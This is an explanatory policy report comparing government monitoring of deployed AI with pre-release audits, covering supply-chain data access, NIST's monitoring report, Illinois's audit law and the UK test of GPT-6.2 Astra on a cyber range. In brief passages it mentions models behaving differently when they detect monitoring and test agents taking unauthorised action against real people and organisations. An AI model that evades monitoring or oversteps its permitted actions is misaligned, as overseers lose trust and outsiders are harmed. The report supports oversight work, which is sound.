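# Government monitoring of AI systems after release, and how it could complement audits before release

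## What monitoring after release means and who holds the information

Post-deployment monitoring of AI means gathering and analysing information about an AI system's use, behaviour and effects after its release. Other industries have long had similar monitoring. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, tracks the effects of medicines across the population once they are on the market, and can add a warning label or withdraw a drug because of what it finds. With AI, governments have put most of their effort into the period before release. The British and American AI safety institutes, for instance, made voluntary agreements with leading companies to test new models before release. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments and the public know very little about what happens to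 models after they are released. Usually someone does have part of this information, but who has which part depends on how the system reaches its users.

### Evaluations, audits and monitoring

An evaluation is a test, run under controlled conditions, of what a model can do or how it behaves. Giving a model exam questions and marking its answers is one example. In an audit, an independent party checks a system, and often the company behind it, against stated criteria by reading internal documents and records as well as running evaluations. A pre-deployment audit takes place before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, also defines verification separately as confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power was used to train a model.

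Monitoring after release collects information from real use, such as conversation logs, counts of refused requests, complaints and news reports of harm. Users therefore determine what the system faces, whereas in an evaluation the tester does. Monitoring is harder to distinguish from auditing, because an auditor can also examine monitoring data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records a workshop participant asking, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" The most useful answer is probably that an audit ends in a judgement against criteria, while monitoring produces a stream of observations that someone may or may not go on to judge.

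Another participant remarked that outside evaluations "are often one-off events". An audit covers one version of a system at one date. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made Claude Fable 5 generally available in June 2026, and before the end of the year its *Covered Models* page also listed Fable 5.1 and 5.2. An auditor who approved Fable 5 in June would have established nothing about 5.2. A developer can commission a new audit for every version, but a system can also change while the model stays the same, as when an application provider connects it to a web browser or customers start using it for work that nobody had in mind when the auditor drew up the criteria. Audits tied to new versions will miss these changes, and Rao and colleagues list what should trigger a re-evaluation among the field's unsettled questions. Audits need not be one-off, however. *Frontier AI Auditing*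 argues for assessment throughout development and deployment, because a check at a single point in time "can quickly become outdated or incomplete".

### One request through the supply chain

Suppose a recruiter pastes an applicant's CV into a screening tool and asks whether to interview the applicant. The recruiter is the user. The employer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. A software firm, the application provider, built the screening tool. The tool sends the CV and the question to a model running on a model host's servers, then returns the model's answer to the recruiter. The developer, which may be another company, trained the model.

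The recruiter sees the question, the answer and what happens next. The employer has the hiring records and could use them to work out whether the tool's advice favoured one group of applicants over another, but it may not know that the recruiter used AI. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that staff use AI services on personal accounts and devices. The application provider receives all its customers' requests, so it knows what people use the tool for, but it does not usually learn who got the job. The host receives the same text, along with text from many other applications, and knows how much each customer uses its service. Its customers expect confidentiality, though hosts may process the data anonymously for safety monitoring or commercial purposes.

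A developer that does not host its own model may not know how people use it unless a company further down the chain finds out and passes the information up. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection letter, has no logs, and may never learn that a model had a part in the decision. The companies that hold the logs do not see the harm to the applicant.

This chain is relatively short for ChatGPT. OpenAI develops the models, hosts them and provides the application, although it may rent the servers. It therefore holds the account details, prompts and answers, as well as logs of the intermediate reasoning its reasoning models produce before answering. A government with a question about ChatGPT can direct it to OpenAI, but the company cannot see what users do with an answer after they close the window.

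When a customer uses a model through another company's cloud, the developer may have no record of the conversation. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs models from many developers. Under the standard arrangement described on AWS's *Data protection* page, the developer delivers its software, AWS copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, and the developer cannot access the logs or customers' prompts and outputs. AWS may not have much of this data later either, because customers choose how long AWS keeps it. Under the strictest setting on AWS's *Data retention* page, AWS writes neither the request nor the response to durable storage. If a customer had chosen that setting, an investigator who arrived a week after an incident would find no record of the conversation at AWS or the developer, and could get one only if the application provider had kept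 it.

Anthropic changed these terms for its most capable models from June 9, 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) says that prompts and outputs are kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, to support the company's safety work. Its other models kept their existing terms. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), anyone who wanted to use Fable 5 or the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to accept a setting that sends prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people may review them. Data from earlier Claude models on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS. Anthropic later announced that organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations made the June rule difficult could keep the monitoring data in their own cloud infrastructure, with the change due to begin in phases in autumn 2026.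 A developer's access to usage data therefore depends at least as much on contracts as on technology, and the contracts can change within months. The June rule gave Anthropic more information about its models but did not by itself give governments access to that information.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Meta's Llama 2 is an example. Many organisations run such models on a cloud company's servers, and the cloud company, as host, still receives the prompts. But when a firm or individual runs the model on their own machine, no outside company receives anything. A government that wanted usage data would have to approach many small operators one by one. It also could not count on the developer to recall a faulty model. Another workshop participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible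 to retract".

### Three kinds of information

Stein and Dunlop (2024) wrote *Safe beyond sale* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The article sorts the information that exists after release under three questions: who uses AI, how they use it, and which harms it causes.

Integration information covers which products and sectors have built in a given model, and how widely. The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses' AI use is a rather coarse example, because knowing that a firm uses AI does not reveal which model it depends on. Model hosts could provide more detail by reporting how much their customers in each industry use each model. A regulator might then notice that most of a country's hospitals, say, relied on the same one. Hosts have a commercial reason to withhold these figures, which would show competitors where the gaps in the market are. When Stein and Dunlop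 wrote in June 2024, integration information was available only through high-level surveys and data on online activity.

Usage information covers what people and software agents do with an AI application. Application providers hold most of it, but researchers have also collected some directly from users. The WildChat project, for instance, gathered a million logs of ChatGPT conversations from users who consented to share them. This method respects privacy but skews the sample, because people who know they are sharing their conversations are not typical of other users.

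The last kind concerns incidents and impacts. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, and each law sets its own threshold for what counts. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for bad advice that its chatbot had given a passenger. If an employee had caught the mistake before the passenger acted on it, the event would have been a near miss, which is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Impacts also include slower effects that cannot be seen in any single event, such as changes in employment.

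*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that laws and standards mostly make developers, providers and deployers responsible for monitoring. These companies work from the data they can access, while public incident databases draw on press reports and public disclosures. The databases can reveal harms that a provider would never find in its own logs, but they also reflect what the press chooses to cover. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who objected that incident monitoring is "so dependent on news coverage".

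None of the three kinds of information is very useful alone. Ten complaints about a CV-screening tool would be alarming if it had handled a hundred CVs, but much less so if it had handled ten million. To interpret the complaints, you need to know the exposure, which is the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, and that figure has to come from usage information. This is one reason why Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to practise "interconnected" monitoring, which links the three kinds of information to each other and to specific corrective measures.

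### NIST AI 800-4

Rao and colleagues published NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026. They worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST unit that tests AI models. They began in April 2025 with 23 papers, from which they drafted a set of monitoring categories, and they asked three language models to propose categories for comparison. Three online workshops followed that April and May, one with 33 federal officials, one with 26 outside specialists and a third with 157 people. The report puts the number of outside experts at about 200, while the attendance figures add up to 216 and the report elsewhere gives a total of more than 250. Meanwhile the reading list grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks into six categories of monitoring and a long list of obstacles, and the team did the same with extracts from the papers.

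| Category | Question it answers | An obstacle that Rao and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Few reliable sets of correct answers to check outputs against |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little knowledge of who the users are, for example children or doctors |
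| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Models that may behave differently when they detect monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to laws and other rules? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit to people |

The report records informed opinion. The staff took notes but made no recordings, nobody tested a monitoring method, and the literature review stops at June 2025. The report is also not independent of the people who advocate government monitoring. Two works by Stein and co-authors were among the five papers that the search began with, and Merlin Stein, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, reviewed a draft. The report's statement that people across the field agree on the need for monitoring therefore adds less to their case than it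 might seem to. The obstacles it describes deserve more weight, because many of the participants were describing difficulties in their own work. A public follow-up may be slow to come, because the centre has since changed its name and stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Rao and colleagues also define monitoring narrowly, as the measurement of an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out adoption, economic trends and other indicators of the state of society. Their category of large-scale impacts fits this definition because it concerns properties of a system that have wide effects. Monitoring in this sense could include checking whether a screening tool treats two groups of applicants differently, but not measuring what share of the country's employers rely on it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop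 want that second kind of figure, broken down by sector and region, so that governments can compare it with data on jobs and incomes. Most integration information therefore falls outside Rao and colleagues' definition but is central to what Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop mean by monitoring. A company and a government could both promise "monitoring" and mean quite different things.

There are three main views of what governments should do. The first is that they should rely on audits before release, when an independent checker can examine the system closely and the developer can still fix or withhold it. The second is that they should collect and link data on usage, incidents and impacts, because harm arises in real use, which no test fully anticipates. The third is that they should leave monitoring to the developers and let them report voluntarily. This is close to the safety pact of September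 2026, in which President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", ABC News reported.

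## The case for relying on audits before release

People who want governments to rely on audits before release worry most about irreversible harms. They can point to medicines, for which the United States required approval before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed over 100 people. It tightened the rules again after the thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recounts this history, argues that "avoiding the greatest risks of AI systems requires greater foresight to forestall catastrophe".

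A regulator that waits for monitoring data learns about a danger only after people have been exposed to it. That may be tolerable with a faulty CV-screening tool, because the employer can find the applicants it wrongly rejected and interview them. Waiting is much less tolerable for the catastrophic risks described in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon.

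The argument is even stronger for open-weight models. Nobody can recall them after release, so the check before release is the last chance to withhold one. But *Frontier AI Auditing*, the fullest proposal for audits, focuses on models whose weights stay private, and only part of its scheme applies to open-weight models.

A regulator also has more influence over a developer before release. The developer wants to launch, its engineers can still retrain the model or add safeguards, and no hospital or bank depends on the model yet. Ordering a withdrawal a year later would take the product away from every customer, so a regulator would probably hesitate to do it. An early audit of a model also benefits every product built on it, including the screening tool in the hiring example.

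Some evidence suggests that early checks lead to repairs. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. It is hard to know how much harm those problems would have done, or how soon monitoring would have exposed them.

Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors wrote that proposal. Several of them work for organisations that test or audit AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the answer. They want audits to continue after release and to complement regulation, so they don't support relying only on audits before release. Singer and colleagues (2026) come closer to that view in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, where they predict that many governments will want confidence in safety testing "before they allow models to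 be deployed".

### How an audit works

Suppose a developer hires an outside auditor three months before it plans to release a model. They first agree on the audit's scope. Brundage and his co-authors propose that it cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting critical files; theft of model weights or user data; and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm.

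That comparison is mildly reassuring, but a database of separate events captures slow changes poorly. The scheme excludes, by design, effects such as the gradual loss of skills or the transformation of the economy, so an auditor who followed it would not ask what share of a country's employers rely on one model.

A developer can do harm with a model it never releases, for instance by using it internally without adequate controls or by letting someone steal it. The auditor therefore examines the company's computer security and how its managers make safety decisions, as well as the model's behaviour.

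At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could only send prompts and read the answers, as any customer can. An auditor needs more access, potentially including the model's internals, training records, figures on how the company divides its computing power, minutes of governance meetings and interviews with staff. Developers have good reasons to guard this material, but they can let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, as companies in other industries already do.

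The auditor then runs tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own measures, because a developer that chooses them can pick tests its model will pass. Some of the testing should be adversarial, with people looking for ways around the safeguards, for example by combining several small weaknesses that would each look harmless on a checklist.

Other members of the team read documents. If the developer claims to test every model for biological risks before its own staff may use it, the auditor asks for the test results, checks their dates and interviews whoever signed them off. Evaluations alone would miss a failure to follow this procedure, because a model could do well on every test even if the developer doesn't carry out the checks that are supposed to catch the next dangerous model.

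In the findings, the auditor sets out the scope, conclusions and reasoning, recommends changes and states how much confidence the work justifies. Brundage and his co-authors propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for expressing that confidence. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. At level 2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. At level 4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. They recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2, as a near-term goal, for those closest to the state of the art.

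The developer can correct factual errors in the report before the auditor finishes it. The developer's board then receives the full report, regulators may receive it too, and the public usually gets a summary or a redacted copy. The auditor normally has no authority to decide whether to release the model, so someone else must make that decision.

### Who can stop a release

When a government tests a model under a voluntary agreement, its staff can warn and advise, but the developer decides. A private auditor is in the same position unless a law, an insurer or a large customer makes a good result a condition of doing business. Under an approval regime like the one for medicines, the company may not sell the product until the regulator consents. Only an approval regime makes full use of the leverage that exists before release, and it requires officials who can judge the evidence.

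*Frontier AI Auditing* favours private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and partly because concentrating oversight in one institution would be unwise. The paper acknowledges that private auditing has also failed. Auditors missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and the paper attributes such failures to audit firms earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. A frontier AI auditor could easily become just as dependent on a few clients, since there are so few frontier developers. In aviation, the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX showed the danger of a regulator letting a manufacturer do too much of its own certification.

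The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates AI models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with major developers. The arrangement dates from the Biden administration, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

On June 2, 2026, President Trump added another channel through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier outline proposed 90 days, according to Washington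 Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The order does not mention the Commerce Department's centre, as Axios pointed out, although it lists the Commerce Secretary among the officials to consult. The centre's agreements are separate from the new framework, and the order concerns only cyber capabilities.

The order also bars reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer can decline testing, or take part and release the model regardless of what the testers find. Companies that want government contracts may face more pressure than the text suggests, and TechTarget questions whether participation will really be voluntary for them. But informal pressure is much weaker than the power to withhold approval, and it doesn't affect developers that sell only to the public.

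Illinois will require some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The law, SB 315, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with the backing of AI companies, as Governing reported. Similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

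The Illinois General Assembly addressed several familiar weaknesses of auditing. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy.

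The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their processes work. That description is fair, but the audit is narrow. The developer must publish a framework with its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the framework and the related duties. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are safe enough, so a company with a lax framework could follow it faithfully and get a clean report.

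Illinois has created the strongest audit duty in the United States, but the audit does not have to take place before release, so it is not a pre-deployment audit in the sense used here. When a developer deploys a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators took part, but apparently it does not have to involve any. The annual audit may come months later. The X Radio reported that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue for any company the audit duty covers.

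### The UK test of GPT-6.2 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute describes its role as "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public". Its tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, are probably the best recent example of what such work can provide. The institute used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers can attack without touching a real one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute gave the new range, Zero Energy, stronger security controls and left no deliberate way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

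*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that designing, building and securing the cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps took five months, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models then had to compromise the network without human help.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
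| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault, not a failure by the model, stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older model's failures suggest that the range was not simply easy. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

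The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which remain on in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulated company had no security team watching for intruders and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore reveals little about how often a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. It is much better evidence of what the model could do if someone removed or bypassed the safeguards, which is what a government would want to know before release.

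Monitoring would probably have revealed this only after someone had broken into a real network. Logs from security firms that use AI to test their clients' systems might have contained earlier signs of it, but they would not have included twelve comparable runs against the same target, or an older model's failures to set beside them.

The test did not prevent the model's release, though. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. OpenAI itself rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", a level it defines partly by the ability to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The institute published its results on December 1, and the National Cyber Security Centre responded with a public warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*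 (2026). Organisations outside the testing therefore got the institute's evidence about two weeks after the launch, when it could help them strengthen their defences but could no longer affect the decision to release.

Another check had made GPT-6 Astra seem less dangerous. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, because testers can mean different things by "hardened". Still, an official deciding whether to approve the model might have decided differently depending on which finding they had read.

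Testing can also harm people outside the laboratory. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute runs such tests with access to the open internet and with some safety filters off. Testing before release still puts far fewer people at risk than releasing an untested model would.

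### The snapshot objection

Critics object that audits soon go out of date as AI systems gain new versions, tools and uses. Advocates of auditing largely accept this. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some findings may become misleading "within days or weeks", and notes that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders the access they need to reassess them.

Supporters of audits propose repeating them, with different parts on different schedules. A company's governance and safety culture change slowly, so an auditor can examine them in depth at intervals. A major release or a serious incident should prompt an extra review. Automated checks can run continuously on things that change quickly, such as how the model responds to requests through its programming interface. Auditors should state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding should lapse when those assumptions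 no longer hold. For example, if an auditor approved a model on the assumption that it could not browse the web, the approval would end when the developer gave it a browser.

Reviews are a good answer to the problem of new versions if they happen often enough. The annual audit in Illinois may be too infrequent, because a developer that released new versions as often as Anthropic did with Claude Fable in 2026 could release and replace a model between audits.

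The reply is weaker when the model stays the same but its use changes. A developer knows when it has added a browser, but it may not know that hospitals have begun to use a general-purpose chatbot for triage, or that a customer's employees have stopped checking its answers. An auditor can respond to such a change only after someone has noticed it, which requires information gathered after release.

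## The case for governments linking usage, incident and impact data

Auditors need to know that hospitals are using a chatbot for triage before they can audit it for that use. In a 2024 paper, Stein and colleagues argue that governments should take the lead in gathering this kind of information, by collecting and linking data on AI integration, usage and incidents. The short paper lists figures that officials could start requesting, and later researchers have adopted its categories.

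### Why governments

The argument starts from the claim that risk arises from real use. A CV-screening tool can discriminate only against people whose applications it handles, and the harm depends on how many employers use it and whether recruiters question its advice. Before release, an evaluator could discover that a model ranks CVs with certain names lower, but not how many employers would come to rely on it. Stein and colleagues conclude that information from before release is insufficient, not that it is useless, and many advocates of audits would agree.

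The next premise is that companies have little incentive to share what they know. Some already search their usage data for misuse, but publishing the results could help competitors or embarrass the company. Rao and colleagues heard similar complaints in their workshops, where one participant described a "lack of incentives to report incidents". Confidentiality agreements with business customers can also stop a company from sharing its logs.

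*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes disclosure overall as limited, but reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published anonymised, high-level statistics on how people use their products. A company that publishes voluntarily also chooses which figures to publish.

Researchers, journalists and charities have exposed many harms, but they mostly lack access to companies' data and rely on substitutes such as estimates of web traffic. Stein and colleagues therefore conclude that governments appear best placed to lead. A government can require companies to report, receive voluntary reports as a neutral party, and pay for someone to follow up on the reports.

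The last step of the argument, that governments should link the data, is the weakest because it relies on ruling out the alternatives. Companies may be unwilling to do it and researchers unable, but that doesn't show that governments would do it well. They would need staff who understood the data. They also use AI themselves, so they would sometimes have to expose their own departments' failures.

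Surveillance is another danger. In their Ada Lovelace Institute article, Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI "limits political freedom", especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. They mention that governments could restrict usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Most of the figures in the later paper are totals that contain no personal data, which reduces the danger but does not remove it.

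### Two meanings of "interconnected"

Stein and colleagues use "interconnected" partly to mean that governments should link different kinds of data. Suppose that rejected applicants in several cities complain to an employment regulator about different companies. The complaints look unrelated until the regulator learns from application providers that all the companies use AI screening tools, and from model hosts that all the tools run on the same model. The regulator can then investigate the model as a possible common cause, though it doesn't yet have proof that the model was at fault. Stein and colleagues similarly suggest that usage data might reveal that a few systems screen CVs for many employers, in which case one bias could shut the same people out of many jobs.

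Governments could also compare AI data with ordinary economic statistics, for example AI use in each region with local employment. Stein and colleagues say that causal connections can be inferred from such comparisons, which is optimistic because regions that adopt AI quickly probably differ from the others in many other ways.

Stein and colleagues also use "linking" to mean that governments should connect what they learn to specific corrective measures. In the CV example, the regulator's finding has to reach a developer who can retrain the model, a provider who can switch off the feature or an employer who can review the rejections. Stein and colleagues give the example of combining incident reports with the reasoning logs of o1, an OpenAI model, to choose safeguards against large-scale misinformation. They point out that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard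 corrective actions.

A ministry could easily link usage, incident and impact data in an excellent database that no regulator ever consulted. A participant in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

### Earlier versions of the idea

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, then at the University of Cambridge and Anthropic respectively, made a similar case before ChatGPT existed, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but had no comparable measures for AI, so new uses such as facial recognition and deepfakes kept surprising them.

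Whittlestone and Clark also used facial recognition as their main example of how monitoring could improve on audits. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project tested commercial computer vision systems and found that they performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response. The following year NIST evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark described both projects as periodic audits. They wanted governments to test systems on the market continuously, because suppliers keep updating them.

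Whittlestone and Clark's programme was broader than the later one from Stein and colleagues, because it also covered research papers, benchmark results and the computing power that goes into new models. It was also much less intrusive. In a footnote, they said that governments would not seek more information than "a standard customer could expect to get". Stein and colleagues want figures that no customer can get, such as how much each industry uses a host's models. A government could begin most of Whittlestone and Clark's programme without new legal powers, but it would have to rely on surveys to learn how many hospitals depended on one model.

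Whittlestone and Clark worried that a government would set up a "measurement body" unconnected to the officials who make decisions. They recommended small pilot projects, each with a clear policy need and a known user in government. Their suggestions included counting AI systems in each sector, tracking AI's use for economically important tasks and recording cases of harm nationally. These correspond closely to the integration, usage and incident information that Stein and Dunlop described three years later.

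They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful systems that governments lacked the tools to address, politicians caught by surprise would pass hurried laws, and industry would fund measurement schemes that suited its own interests. They gave no dates or measures for judging these predictions, so it is hard to say whether they were right.

Stein and Dunlop's *Safe beyond sale*, partly a summary of Stein's doctoral research, also described who in the supply chain holds which information and suggested how regulators might use it. If many critical industries relied on a model, for instance, the EU could label it a systemic risk under its AI Act. If people used a model for hiring, regulators could demand higher reliability. Stein and Dunlop wanted large AI companies to make a senior employee, with a support team, accountable for risks after release. They cautioned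 that monitoring was "not a silver bullet".

### What governments should do

The later paper makes four recommendations, starting with incident monitoring. A government could begin cheaply by asking a team that already catalogues AI risks, such as the UK's Central AI Risk Function, to collect public reports of harm and check its risk estimates against them. It could later create an ombudsman for citizens' complaints, require companies to report major incidents, or combine what regulators in different sectors already hear about AI-related incidents. Stein and colleagues favour this gradual approach because it is hard to predict which reporting process will work best.

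They also recommend that governments set up ways of obtaining information, and they describe three routes.

The easiest way for governments to get this data is to ask companies for it. Officials could request particular statistics, such as an application's number of users, or arrange a regular supply of data. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies. Governments could also extend the agreements under which developers let them test models before release. Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up and easy to change, but they depend on goodwill, so governments will learn most about the companies most willing to share information. Stein and Dunlop reported in 2024 that AI companies had declined to commit to voluntary information sharing with public bodies.

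A legal mandate also covers companies that are unwilling to share data voluntarily. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the statistics office compel businesses to answer its surveys, and Stein and colleagues propose this as a model for AI. When they wrote, the EU's AI Act already required some reporting. The difficulty is that officials must know enough to ask for the right information.

Governments can also fund independent researchers, get them access to companies' data and protect their investigations. These researchers may notice problems that officials did not think to ask about. Government funding matters because industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right.

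The other recommendations concern staff and technology. Stein and colleagues expect officials to learn by requesting a figure, analysing it, judging whether it was useful and then deciding what to request next. This requires people with time to do the analysis, in government or in organisations it funds.

Rao and colleagues want governments to encourage watermarks and other records of where AI-generated content came from. They also want AI agents (systems that take actions for a user) to carry identifiers, which would show a website that a visitor was an agent and which developer was accountable for it. They found that the use of these identifiers was not yet standardised. According to research they cite, hostile users can easily remove watermarks from text.

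### Nine figures to request

The paper's most practical contribution is a list of nine data points. Stein and colleagues call the list preliminary and give a drawback for each item.

| Data point | Purpose | Who holds it | Drawback | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total amount of processing | See how common AI applications are and how fast they are growing, so as to direct research | Model hosts | Coarse; a survey may be enough | The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million active EU users |
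| Use by sector | Find critical sectors that rely too heavily on AI or on a few suppliers | Model hosts | May show competitors where the market has gaps | US Census Bureau survey of businesses' AI use |
| Use by region | Compare AI adoption with local economic results | Model hosts | May show competitors where the market has gaps | Regional statistics behind digital inclusion policies |
| Time that a host's service is unavailable | Limit the damage from outages as reliance on AI grows | Model hosts | Competition already gives hosts a reason to avoid outages | The UK's Financial Conduct Authority monitors the reliability of payment services |
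| Intended use, such as CV screening or therapy | Decide which uses regulators should deal with first | Application providers | May show competitors where the market has gaps | The US Food and Drug Administration monitors the use of medicines |
| How much applications use tools, such as web browsers | Judge how far AI could act on its own | Application providers | The choice of tools may be a trade secret | None; specific to AI |
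| Anonymised conversations, with users' consent | Study flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Application providers | Privacy; people who know they are sharing are not typical users | Anonymised payment data that the UK statistics office receives |
| Misuse figures, such as refused requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies that screen requests and accounts | Companies may look less hard for misuse; attackers may learn from the figures | Reports on content moderation under the Digital Services Act |
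| Incidents | Prevent repeated failures and respond to crises | Scattered; outside observation often helps most | Cost to companies; difficulty of defining an incident | Incident reporting in several other industries |

Four of the nine drawbacks are commercial, which supports the premise that companies will not volunteer this information. Confidentiality would make them more willing to share it, but Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have conflicted with public safety in other industries where governments promised full confidentiality. They add that limited publication could help new companies find and enter poorly served markets.

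Misuse figures are probably the hardest to interpret. If one company closes a thousand accounts for misuse and another closes ten, the first may have more criminals among its customers or may be better at catching them. Penalising the company with the higher number would encourage companies to stop looking for misuse. To interpret the figures, a regulator would need to know how each company searched for misuse, which an auditor could examine.

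As of July 2025, there was also no consensus on the definition of an incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper uses a working definition that includes near misses. Including them would give a government earlier warnings, but also many more reports to read.

### How strong the evidence is

Stein and colleagues call their work a position paper. They did not test a monitoring scheme and leave the question of which approaches work to future research. They rely on analogies with other industries, where they say monitoring has been "at least partly effective". They acknowledge, for example, that accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths only in high-income countries.

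The precedents in the table support the proposal more as a feasible way to collect information than as a way to make AI safer. The supply of payment data to the UK statistics office shows that businesses can regularly give a government sensitive information without revealing individual customers. It does not show that collecting similar data about AI would prevent any harm, and neither do the Census Bureau's survey or the regional statistics.

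Stein and colleagues also don't estimate what the scheme would cost. They put incidents first but don't rank the other data points, and they don't say how bad a figure would have to be before a regulator should step in. That last omission is the most serious, because connecting data to corrective measures is half of what they mean by "interconnected".

### Support since 2024

Many later writers have supported at least part of the proposal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called for better monitoring after release and described a government-run system to which developers and downstream users could report harmful events. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, at Stanford University, argue that such reporting would fill a gap left by pre-release tests, because many risks depend on context and may become apparent only in use.

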